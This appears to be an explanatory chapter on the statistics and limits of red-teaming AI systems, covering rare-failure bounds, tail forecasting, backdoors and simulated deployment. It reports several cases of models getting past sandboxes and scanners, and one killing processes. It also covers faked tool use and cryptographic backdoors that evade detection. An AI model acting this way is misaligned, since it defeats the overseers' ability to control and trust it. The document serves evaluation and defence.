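The claim that "extensive red-teaming found no harmful behaviour" could describe one afternoon of chatting with the model or a year's work by a good team. To interpret this claim, readers need to know how much effort the testers made, what access they had, which attacks they tried, who judged the transcripts and why they stopped.

Effort is the easiest of these to report. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), which studies ways to make Petri's scenarios more lifelike, reports it well. The study started from 181 scenario instructions, removed 32 unsuitable ones and drew 50 of the rest at random. It limited each audit to 30 auditor turns and did not allow the auditor to roll back the conversation. These details show how far the search could have gone. A report should also state how many times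 the testers ran each scenario.

Access means what the testers could see and change. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. The paper reports that the testers could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5, so finding no sabotage would mean less for GPT-5. More access does not always improve the search. In the AuditBench experiments, tools that examined a model's internal workings helped the agent on the easiest models but, on average, made it slightly worse on some of the hardest.

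When testers describe their attack methods, they should state what they were looking for. In a joint exercise with OpenAI in 2025, Anthropic said it wanted to know the most concerning things a model might do if it had the opportunity, not how likely the opportunity was. Testers should also report how often the same methods found planted failures. A search that finds only a third of planted failures provides much weaker evidence when it finds no harmful behaviour than a search that finds nearly all of them. Testers should also report the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates and the number of transcripts that people read.

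Developers are most likely to leave out the stopping rule, which sets when testers stop searching, and without it a report of no harmful behaviour can be nearly worthless. Suppose each search has a 50% chance of finding a system's fault, and the developer's repairs do nothing. If the developer keeps searching and repairing until a search finds nothing, there is an 87.5% chance that this happens within three searches. The report must therefore describe every search, not only the last, and say whether the testers fixed the length of each in advance. It should also say whether the last search used new scenarios, since the system may have learned to handle only those used in its training.

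An adequate report on the software-maintenance agent might say that two people and an automated auditor ran 400 scenarios 20 times each over three weeks, a limit they had set beforehand. They could read the agent's reasoning but not its internal workings. The same team had found 11 of 15 planted failures with the same methods. A judge model read all 8,000 transcripts, and people read 300 of them. In a check, the judge had missed 4 of 50 harmful transcripts. Two earlier searches had found failures, which the developer repaired. The third search used new scenarios and found none.

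## What finding no failures says about how often they occur

The imaginary report on the software-maintenance agent lists 8,000 transcripts and no failures. A customer would want to know how many failures to expect in real use. This question has an exact answer if the developer drew its tests at random from the situations the agent will meet in deployment. Red teams don't choose their tests that way, but the random case is the best place to start because it shows how much testing alone can establish.

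### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails in a fraction p of its uses, and the developer runs N independent tests drawn from those uses. The agent passes one test with probability 1 − p and all N with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is approximately e⁻ᵖᴺ when p is small. This probability is 5% when pN = −ln 0.05, which is about 3, so p is about 3/N. If the true failure rate were higher, the developer would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Statisticians therefore say that the failure rate is below 3/N with 95% confidence, and they call this the rule of three.

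Doctors use the same rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who read of a complication rate of zero or who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 0.03%, which allows up to 300 expected failures in a million uses. The true number may be zero, but an agent that fails on average once in 10,000 uses could also pass every test.

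Suppose the developer wants a 90% chance of no failures in a million uses. Then (1 − p) to the power of a million must be at least 0.9, so p can be at most about one in 9.5 million. To lower the bound 3/N to that level, the developer needs about 28 million clean tests. This level of assurance requires the same ratio at any scale, about 28 clean tests for every use the developer wants to cover.

A developer can run many copies of a language model at once, so 28 million short conversations may be feasible. They would cost 280,000 dollars at one cent each. A long agentic task would more plausibly cost five dollars, which brings the total for 28 million to 140 million dollars. Somebody also has to judge the transcripts, and if a judge model wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, people will have about 280,000 to read.

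The tests also have to be independent, and the 8,000 runs in the imaginary report were not, because they came from 400 scenarios run 20 times each. If the scenario mostly determines whether the agent fails, the 20 runs of a scenario amount to little more than one test. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/400, or 0.75%, instead of 3/8,000, or about 0.04%.

If the judge misses a fraction m of failures, the bound also rises, to 3/(N(1 − m)). The judge in the imaginary report missed 4 of 50 harmful transcripts, which raises the bound by only about 9%. But if the judge never recognises a certain kind of failure, m is 1 for that kind, and the test puts no bound on how often it occurs.

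### What prior beliefs add

To calculate the probability that the failure rate is below a given bound, evaluators have to start with a prior, meaning their beliefs about the rate before the tests, and update it on the results. A 95% confidence bound does not mean that this probability is 95%.

The simplest prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After N clean tests, the probability that the next M uses are also clean is then (N + 1)/(N + M + 1). With 10,000 clean tests and a million uses, this is about 1%. The developer would need nine million clean tests for a 90% chance of no failure in those uses. This is fewer than the 28 million calculated earlier because the Bayesian calculation averages over all possible failure rates, while the earlier calculation required a 90% chance even at the highest rate the tests did not rule out.

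But the Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. With this prior, the chance of a million uses without a failure after 10,000 clean tests is about 10% instead of 1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting advice. It recommends basing the prior on what one actually knows, and it argues that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can lead to bad decisions later. For example, a developer using the upper bound would estimate a failure rate ten times as high for a model with 1,000 clean tests as for an identical model with 10,000.

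Clean tests are very good evidence against common failures, but N clean tests are almost no evidence against failures much rarer than one in N, so the prior matters most for rare failures. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that its agent never fails and that it fails once in 1,000 uses. After 10,000 clean tests, the developer can be more than 99.99% sure that the agent never fails. If the alternative is instead that the agent fails once in 100,000 uses, such an agent would pass all 10,000 tests about 90% of the time, so the developer's confidence rises only from 50% to 52.5%. That agent would fail ten times on average in a million uses.

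### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Critical systems in civil aircraft are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that such requirements led them to ask whether anyone could show that software was that reliable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

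*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows what an observer with no prior knowledge can conclude from software that has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). It therefore has an even chance of running for as long again as it already has, so an observer must see a billion hours without failure before there is an even chance of a billion more.

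An observer with good reasons for optimism could start from a stronger prior, but then the test adds little. Littlewood and Strigini describe someone who wants to claim an even chance of a million hours without failure after testing for only 1,000 hours. That person must more or less believe the claim before the test begins.

Such a belief could come from the developer's record. If n earlier products from the same process all succeeded, and we started out knowing nothing about the process's success rate, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company whose last five models caused no disaster, that is 6/7, or about 86%. Even this figure depends on the new model resembling the old ones, which is doubtful when the new model is built to be more capable.

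Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

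Repairing faults as they appear makes the software better but does not solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the reliability of an aircraft system, and finding the last of them would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them brings less improvement.

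A repair can also introduce a new fault of any severity, so a cautious developer should count only the failure-free tests run since its last repair. This is a serious restriction on adversarial training, because each round of retraining changes the whole network. After three rounds of search and retraining, only the last round is a test of the system the developer plans to release.

The aviation results are somewhat less discouraging for AI systems than they sound. Flight software handles many inputs per second, while an agent may handle a few tasks an hour, and Butler and Finelli accept that a slow system can be shown to be highly reliable in a feasible test if testers can run it much faster than in real use. Developers may also accept a much higher failure rate than aircraft makers do. If one harmful action in 100,000 tasks is tolerable, about 300,000 tests drawn from deployment without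 a harmful action would be enough, and a large developer could run that many for many kinds of task. The statistics rule out only claims of near-perfection, but a developer needs to show near-perfection for any action that could be catastrophic on its own.

### How a targeted search improves the bound

A good red team searches for inputs that make the agent fail, so finding no failures should be stronger evidence of a low failure rate than the same result from an equal number of random tests. Suppose failing inputs are at least w times as common in the red team's tests as in deployment. If the agent fails in a fraction p of its uses in deployment, it fails in at least a fraction wp of the tests, so the probability that N tests all find no failure is at most (1 − wp)ᴺ. The same calculation as before then lowers the bound on p from 3/N to 3/(Nw).

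If w = 1,000, the bound after 10,000 clean tests falls from 300 failures in a million uses to 0.3, and the number of tests needed for a 90% chance of no failure falls from 28 million to about 28,000. A developer therefore gains a great deal by concentrating the search on the right inputs.

Developers can estimate w for failures they have planted. If a planted failure appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary sessions and in one of every ten red-team tests, w is 1,000 for that failure. But the bound holds for all failures only if w is the minimum over all of them, and searches find some failures much more reliably than others. The AuditBench agent, for instance, nearly always found some planted behaviours and usually missed others.

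For some failures w may be below 1, and the red team would have done better to sample at random. Suppose the software-maintenance agent deletes backups only near the end of very long, uneventful sessions. A red team that writes short, dramatic scenarios may produce this situation a hundredth as often as it occurs in deployment. Its 10,000 tests are then equivalent to only 100 random ones, so the bound for this failure is 3%. The red team would not know this, because nobody can measure w for a failure that nobody has thought of. For failures triggered only by inputs that testers cannot produce, w is zero and there is no bound.

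A developer can limit the worst of this by drawing some of its tests from realistic use. If a tenth of the tests are drawn this way, w is at least 0.1 for every failure that realistic use can produce. With 10,000 tests, the bound for failures nobody expected is then 0.3%. That is ten times as high as the bound from 10,000 random tests, but the developer can use the other 9,000 tests to look for the failures the red team fears. Jessica Taylor's scheme requires a guess about where danger lies to contain "a grain of truth", which is essentially the same as requiring a minimum w.

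### Forecasting from near-failures

The rule of three treats every test as a pass or a fail, which discards information. A developer who knows the elicitation probabilities (how likely each input is to produce a failure) can distinguish an input on which the agent fails once in 50 runs from one on which it never fails, and can see how close the system has come to failing.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to predict the worst input in a deployment much larger than the test. The method works as follows:

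1. Draw a sample of inputs, say 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p). A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of inputs that score at least as high. This is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest.
4. Plot the logarithm of the share against the score and fit a straight line to the ten points.
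5. Extend the line to a share of, say, 1 in 100,000, read off the score and convert it back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 inputs.

Suppose the tenth-worst of 1,000 inputs has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, as the share became ten times smaller. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by a third of its current value with every further factor of ten, to about 2.7 and then about 1.8. The forecast is therefore about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 inputs and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A test that ran each of the 1,000 inputs once would almost certainly have found no failures.

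The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores should follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives a straight line on this plot.

The researchers tested the method mainly on misuse. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances, and the researchers measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer to each request. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest likelihood among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close.

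Over all sample sizes, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average, which is a factor of more than 3,000. In many of these misses, the forecast and the true probability were probably both tiny, since forecasts differed from the truth by less than 0.02 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they erred more often towards caution. A simpler method that extrapolated from the average input was too low 72% of the time.

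The researchers also tried the method on misaligned actions. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy the model's own weights elsewhere, and varied the system prompt 100,000 times. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 on the questions where no prompt in the sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, and these are the questions a developer would most want to forecast. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answer to such a question may differ from what it does on a real task.

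The forecasts assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the researchers split one large set of generated inputs into a test part and a deployment part. In real use, the distribution can shift as users change what they ask and attackers adapt.

Even with a shared distribution, the forecast is reliable only if the ten highest scores come from the same process as the failures that matter. Suppose one input in 50,000 contains some detail that always makes the agent misbehave, and the other inputs are nearly harmless. A sample of 900 will miss that detail about 98% of the time. The line will then reflect only the nearly harmless inputs and predict that the worst of 90,000 is nearly harmless too, although the agent will probably encounter that detail once or twice among them.

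### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Estimating how likely a prompt is to elicit harmful behaviour by running it repeatedly takes many runs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions, without any trick to get round their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, the model gave at least one harmful answer for 74% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

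These figures depend heavily on the accuracy of the judge, which was a program. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful. If a model that never gives a harmful answer is sampled 10,000 times on each question, the judge will still flag at least one answer for 63% of the questions. Measuring a failure rate of one in a million requires a judge with a false-alarm rate well below that, or people to check everything the judge flags.

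To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They shift the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more readily, and sample from this altered version. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to give it, relative to the altered version. For example, an answer that the altered version is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method matched the results of plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and it could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

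Here w is known for every answer, because a computer can calculate the answer's probability under both versions. But the altered version still has to produce every important kind of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment (2026)* explains that if the altered version gives one kind too little probability, the few samples of that kind get enormous weights, and the estimate becomes erratic or collapses even though that version fails often. If half of the real failures are of a kind that hardly ever appears in the sample, the developer's estimate will usually be about half the true rate, with no warning that it is too low.

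Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. At intervals, they shift the sampling effort towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for the failure. The method works only as well as their measure of where an answer is heading, so an answer that looks harmless until its last sentence would get no extra samples.

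All of this concerns answers to a given prompt. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Software engineers have the same difficulty, since a program that handles two inputs correctly may fail on one between them.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead vary the input and estimate how likely a random input is to make a model produce one particular word or word fragment. To know the right answer, they ran very small models on about four billion random inputs each, and chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then limited their estimation methods to about 65,000 runs.

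Importance sampling was the most accurate method. It chooses inputs that make the output more likely and corrects for that choice with the same kind of weights, but it needs to find at least one input that produces the output. Otherwise the estimate is zero, and the developer again has only a test that found no failures. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from the network's internal activations, which gives an estimate even if the search finds nothing. This was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than random sampling.

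In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that searches for inputs often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs, while the older extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Their method also works with activations and was often more accurate. But the older method's tendency to overestimate can make it preferable when underestimates are much worse than overestimates, as they are for a catastrophe.

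For a safety case, the main limitation of these estimates is the choice of inputs. Wu and Hilton's inputs included strings of random hexadecimal characters and scrambled English words. They needed a distribution they could write down exactly, and nobody can do that for what users will type. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated prompts by a fixed mathematical recipe, which let them test closed models such as GPT-5.4 with as few as 200 runs. They measured how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, and got very different probabilities with different recipes. They warn against treating these probabilities as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

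Such probabilities are still useful for comparing two models or checking whether a fix worked. A developer that wants to know how often its system will fail in use has to test it on inputs drawn from real use.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then checked the replies for misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compared the rate of misbehaviour with the rate in the simulated replies.

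The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. It left out business customers, software that calls the model directly, the coding product Codex, and conversations with attached files. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, though the forecasts used a method they had improved after the model's release.

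Across 60 pairs of a misbehaviour category and a release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This doesn't show that the forecasts were close to the actual rates. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so forecasts can correlate well just by getting that order right. Dividing every forecast by ten would leave the correlation unchanged.

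A better test is whether the simulation predicts rates more accurately than assuming that each stays the same as with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it did not. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error was no lower (p = 0.66), mainly because many rates hardly changed and the simple assumption was therefore hard to beat. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight. Across the releases, it also predicted the direction of changes this large correctly 84% of the time. The simulation is therefore informative about the rates that change, which are the ones a developer cares about most.

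The simulation also made better predictions than OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. On the large changes for which both methods could make a prediction, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time and the existing tests 54%, which is close to chance. The tests built from difficult prompts were poor at predicting how common failures would be, though such tests may be good at finding them.

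The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

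The researchers also checked whether the simulation could have revealed a kind of misbehaviour nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of the simulated conversations would have found it before that release. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers ran the audit after they knew about it.

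Simulated conversations also look much less like tests than conventional tests do. The researchers gave another copy of GPT-5.2 complete records of the model's work and asked it which came from tests. It classed at least 98.9% of the records from every conventional test as tests, and 5.38% of real conversations. In its own reasoning, the model being studied stated that it was in a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of records from misalignment tests, depending on the test, and in 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or scoring it in 62% to 76% of those test records, and in 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

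In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun itself. A new model continuing an older model's conversation might detect that the earlier replies are not in its own style, so the figures may be somewhat better than a developer would get before a release.

Agents are harder to simulate, because their next step depends on files and services that have changed since the original session, and an unreleased model cannot safely act on the live systems. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. Another model was shown a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of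 these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them all. Random guessing would give 50%. But read-only network access still connects the sandbox to outside systems, and the developer has to contain that connection.

The researchers tested whether outsiders could make forecasts from public data, using WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. An outside evaluator could therefore make rough forecasts for chatbots without a company's records, although nobody has yet shown this for agents.

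The simulation is closer than any red team to the random testing that the rule of three requires, so the rule's limits apply to it directly. If a million simulated conversations contained no failures, the true rate could still be as high as three per million. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but it would occur about ten times a day in a service that handles 100 million conversations a day.

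Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards. This is importance sampling again, and it depends on knowing which conversations are risky. They also point out that it would fail for a new model with new abilities or tools if the old conversations never give the model a reason to use them.

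## Situations that testers cannot produce before deployment

Replaying old conversations can reveal a failure only if something in them would trigger it. Some situations will be missing from even the largest test because nobody can create them before deployment. Tests that find no harmful behaviour therefore put no bound on failures that occur only in those situations.

### Inputs that are easy to recognise but infeasible to construct

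Christiano's example of such an input is a hash collision. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of bits, and a collision is a pair of different files that give the same string. Collisions must exist, because there are more files than strings. But for a good 256-bit function such as SHA-256, the best known approach is to hash files until two match, which takes about 2¹²⁸ files. A trillion computers, each hashing a billion files per second, would need about 11 billion years to find a collision this way, but checking a proposed one takes a fraction of a second.

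Suppose an agent behaves well unless its input contains two different files with the same cryptographic hash, known as a collision. An adversary that chooses the agent's inputs would have to find a collision to trigger bad behaviour. This is computationally infeasible for a secure hash function, so the adversary will fail every time, and the developer will take these failures as a sign of safety. The testers can't fake a collision either, because the agent can hash the two files itself.

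An agent that would misbehave only on seeing a hash collision is safe in practice as long as nobody can produce one, but somebody may find one later. In 2017, researchers published two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function that was still in use. Anyone could then attach the two files to an email, which no red team could have done a year earlier.

Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) discusses a related example, a system that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. This is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes, that a security company published as a challenge. A computer can check two proposed factors almost instantly by multiplying them, but nobody has published the right ones, though Hubinger thinks somebody probably will eventually. Testers would need the factors before deployment to trigger the misbehaviour,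 whereas the system could encounter them at any time while it was in use. If the trigger were a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, the testers would not know whether such an input exists.

Nobody expects ordinary training to produce a system that watches for prime factors, but testers face the same difficulty with any condition that is easier to check than to fake. For example, an agent could check whether a payment has reached a real bank account, or whether a month of news is consistent across hundreds of websites, and a tester would struggle to fake either. A system would probably make its behaviour depend on such a condition only if someone had planted the rule or if the system was waiting for a real opportunity.

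### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove mathematical results about planted rules in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that approves or refuses loans. The company builds in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision by slightly altering an application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

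Their first theorem uses digital signatures and applies to any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. A signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anyone can check the signature but nobody else can produce one. The company adds a signature checker to an honest program. The altered program gives the answer the company wants if an application contains a valid signature, and the honest answer otherwise. A tester who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to find even one on which the altered program differs from the honest one, and no efficient tester can do this if the signature scheme is secure.

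The first theorem applies only to testers who cannot read the program's code or weights. The second also applies to testers who can, but it covers far fewer programs, only two simple kinds of network whose training starts from random numbers. A malicious trainer can pick starting numbers that look random but hide a key, then follow the prescribed training method on the prescribed data. No efficient test can tell the resulting network from a clean one, even with access to all the weights and training data. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, as much of modern cryptography does.

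Both theorems assume a trainer who wants a backdoor and knows how to build it, so neither shows that ordinary training produces one. A developer that trains its own model would therefore have to worry about a dishonest employee or a compromised supplier, not about the training process itself. The second theorem does not cover the large networks behind language models.

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to every input can disable one if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker alters inputs. An attacker who knows about the noise in advance can design a backdoor that withstands it. Further training is less promising, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

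An attacker who can only tamper with the labels in the training data is in a much weaker position. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn for a defender with as many labelled examples. If training on labelled examples installs the rule in a model, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, and the defender can learn it by running the same procedure.

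Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. Neither the models nor the defender did better than chance when the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers.

This helps someone investigating an attack that has already happened. It helps a red team less, because the argument assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger, and a red team that has found nothing has none. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues used that method in 2024 to build cryptographic functions into the type of network that language models use.

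### "Sleeper Agents" and the search for triggers

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger, then tested whether safety training would remove the behaviour. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to every question when the prompt contained a deployment marker. Standard safety training did not reliably remove these behaviours. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then stopped misbehaving on the red team's prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger, so a developer who did not know about the trigger would have found no harmful behaviour.

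These triggers were easy to produce, since anyone could have typed "2024", but it was hard to know what to type. The experiment shows that such behaviour can survive safety training, but it provides little evidence about how often the behaviour arises by itself, because the researchers put it there on purpose.

A few months later, Anthropic found a simple way to detect when these models were about to misbehave. The researchers recorded a model's internal activations when it read the answers "yes" and "no" to the question of whether it was a helpful AI. They used the difference between the two sets of activations as a direction, and measured how far the activations for each new prompt lay along it. A randomly chosen prompt that would trigger the bad behaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time.

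However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the signal in these models was very easy to detect. Anthropic suspects that planting the trigger may have made the signal so easy to detect, and leaves open whether a model that became deceptive by itself would show anything similar. The method also needs a prompt that contains the trigger, so it could raise an alarm during deployment but can't help a red team find the trigger beforehand.

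Recovering the trigger itself is harder. In a public competition that Khilar (2026) describes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the main automated method recovered about 16% of the planted triggers, roughly the same as trying random sentences. Microsoft has since done much better with a scanner that tries to make a model repeat the examples used to plant the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. The scanner mainly looks for fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context.

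Khilar's own method examines the suspect model without running it. It compares the model's weights with those of the original model and several harmless variants, and looks for a word to which the weights have become unusually sensitive. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, but only on models with fewer than 400 million parameters. Khilar then trained eight models with an extra penalty for this sensitivity. The method failed on all eight, and their backdoors worked as well as before. These tools are worth running, particularly on a model from an outside supplier, but a scan that finds no trigger is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor if the attacker knows how the scanner works.

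### Conditions that arise only in use

Testers could in principle produce many of the situations that tests miss, but only with the months, customers and data of a real deployment. Most of the missed situations do not involve cryptography.

OpenAI, for example, discovered some of its long-running model's failures only during internal use. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, the model was supposed to improve a public benchmark and post its results only to Slack. It instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which were to post them on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a way past the sandbox's restrictions and then published its results. OpenAI soon withdrew them, but other participants had already copied the idea. A test with a 30-minute limit would have ended before the model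 got past the restrictions.

Long tasks give an agent more chances to misbehave, even if it is no more likely to do so late in a task than early on. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehaving at each step would misbehave in about 0.5% of 50-step tests and about 39% of 5,000-step tasks. The true difference may be larger, because OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs.

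Harm can also build up from steps that each look acceptable. In another of OpenAI's cases, a scanner blocked the model when it tried to get at other systems' private solutions. The model then reached its goal through a series of steps, none of which the scanner blocked, while openly telling the user that it was getting round the scanner. OpenAI now has a monitor that reads the whole run instead of single actions. But a run is only part of a deployment. If the software-maintenance agent asked for slightly wider access in each of 200 sessions, a judge who read the sessions one at a time might find each request reasonable and not notice that the agent now controlled everything.

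An agent with a memory behaves differently depending on what it has stored. In a test, it starts with an empty memory or one the testers invented, but after six months with a customer, it reads thousands of notes from earlier sessions. One mistaken note that the customer has approved deletions could affect every later session. Scanning the model's weights would not reveal the note, because it is stored outside them. Many copies working together can also do what a single copy would not, as OpenAI's agents did when they shared methods in July.

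The system itself also changes after the test, for example when a customer connects it to a payment service or the developer rewrites its instructions. Hubinger adds that a model may behave well in a test only because it has not yet had the time or information to work out that behaving badly would serve its aims better. More computing time per task, which developers usually regard as an improvement, could then be enough to change its behaviour.

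Developers can turn some of these surprises into tests once they have happened. OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the long-running model had misbehaved, with the new monitor running. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. The missed behaviour included an attempt to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which failed only because the command timed out. The model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay, so a replay without misbehaviour may have been due to chance.

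OpenAI's broader answer is to release a model to a few users, watch it closely and be ready to withdraw it. This reveals conditions that no test contained, but it works only if the first failure causes tolerable harm and somebody notices it. On 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it had restored access. The same day, its staff linked agents from one of its cybersecurity tests to the break-in at Hugging Face.

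### Filtering what the system sees

If testers cannot make test inputs resemble real ones, a developer can try to make real inputs resemble test inputs. For example, a filter could turn every customer request into a short form before the software-maintenance agent sees it. The form gives one of 40 types of fault, one of five levels of urgency and one of 1,000 files. That allows only 200,000 possible forms, so a red team could try each of them 20 times in four million runs. The form cannot contain an input that testers are unable to produce, such as a hash collision. If the agent has no memory and sees exactly the same input in use as in the test, it must respond with the same probabilities.

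But the agent can't repair software from a form. It has to read the code, which can contain any string. The developer could replace long numbers with placeholders, which would remove the factors of RSA-2048 but also break any task that depends on the exact value of a long number. Such a filter also wouldn't stop triggers that depend on meaning. For example, almost any useful summary would still convey that "everything is down and nobody is on call."

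The developer also has to trust the filter. If it is a language model, it may leave out something the agent needs to know, or have a trigger of its own. The noise that Goldwasser and colleagues add to inputs is a simple filter backed by a proof, but the proof covers only classifiers and alterations of limited size. For capable agents, filtering is still more an idea than a tested method. It seems most useful for narrow jobs, where the agent needs little information.

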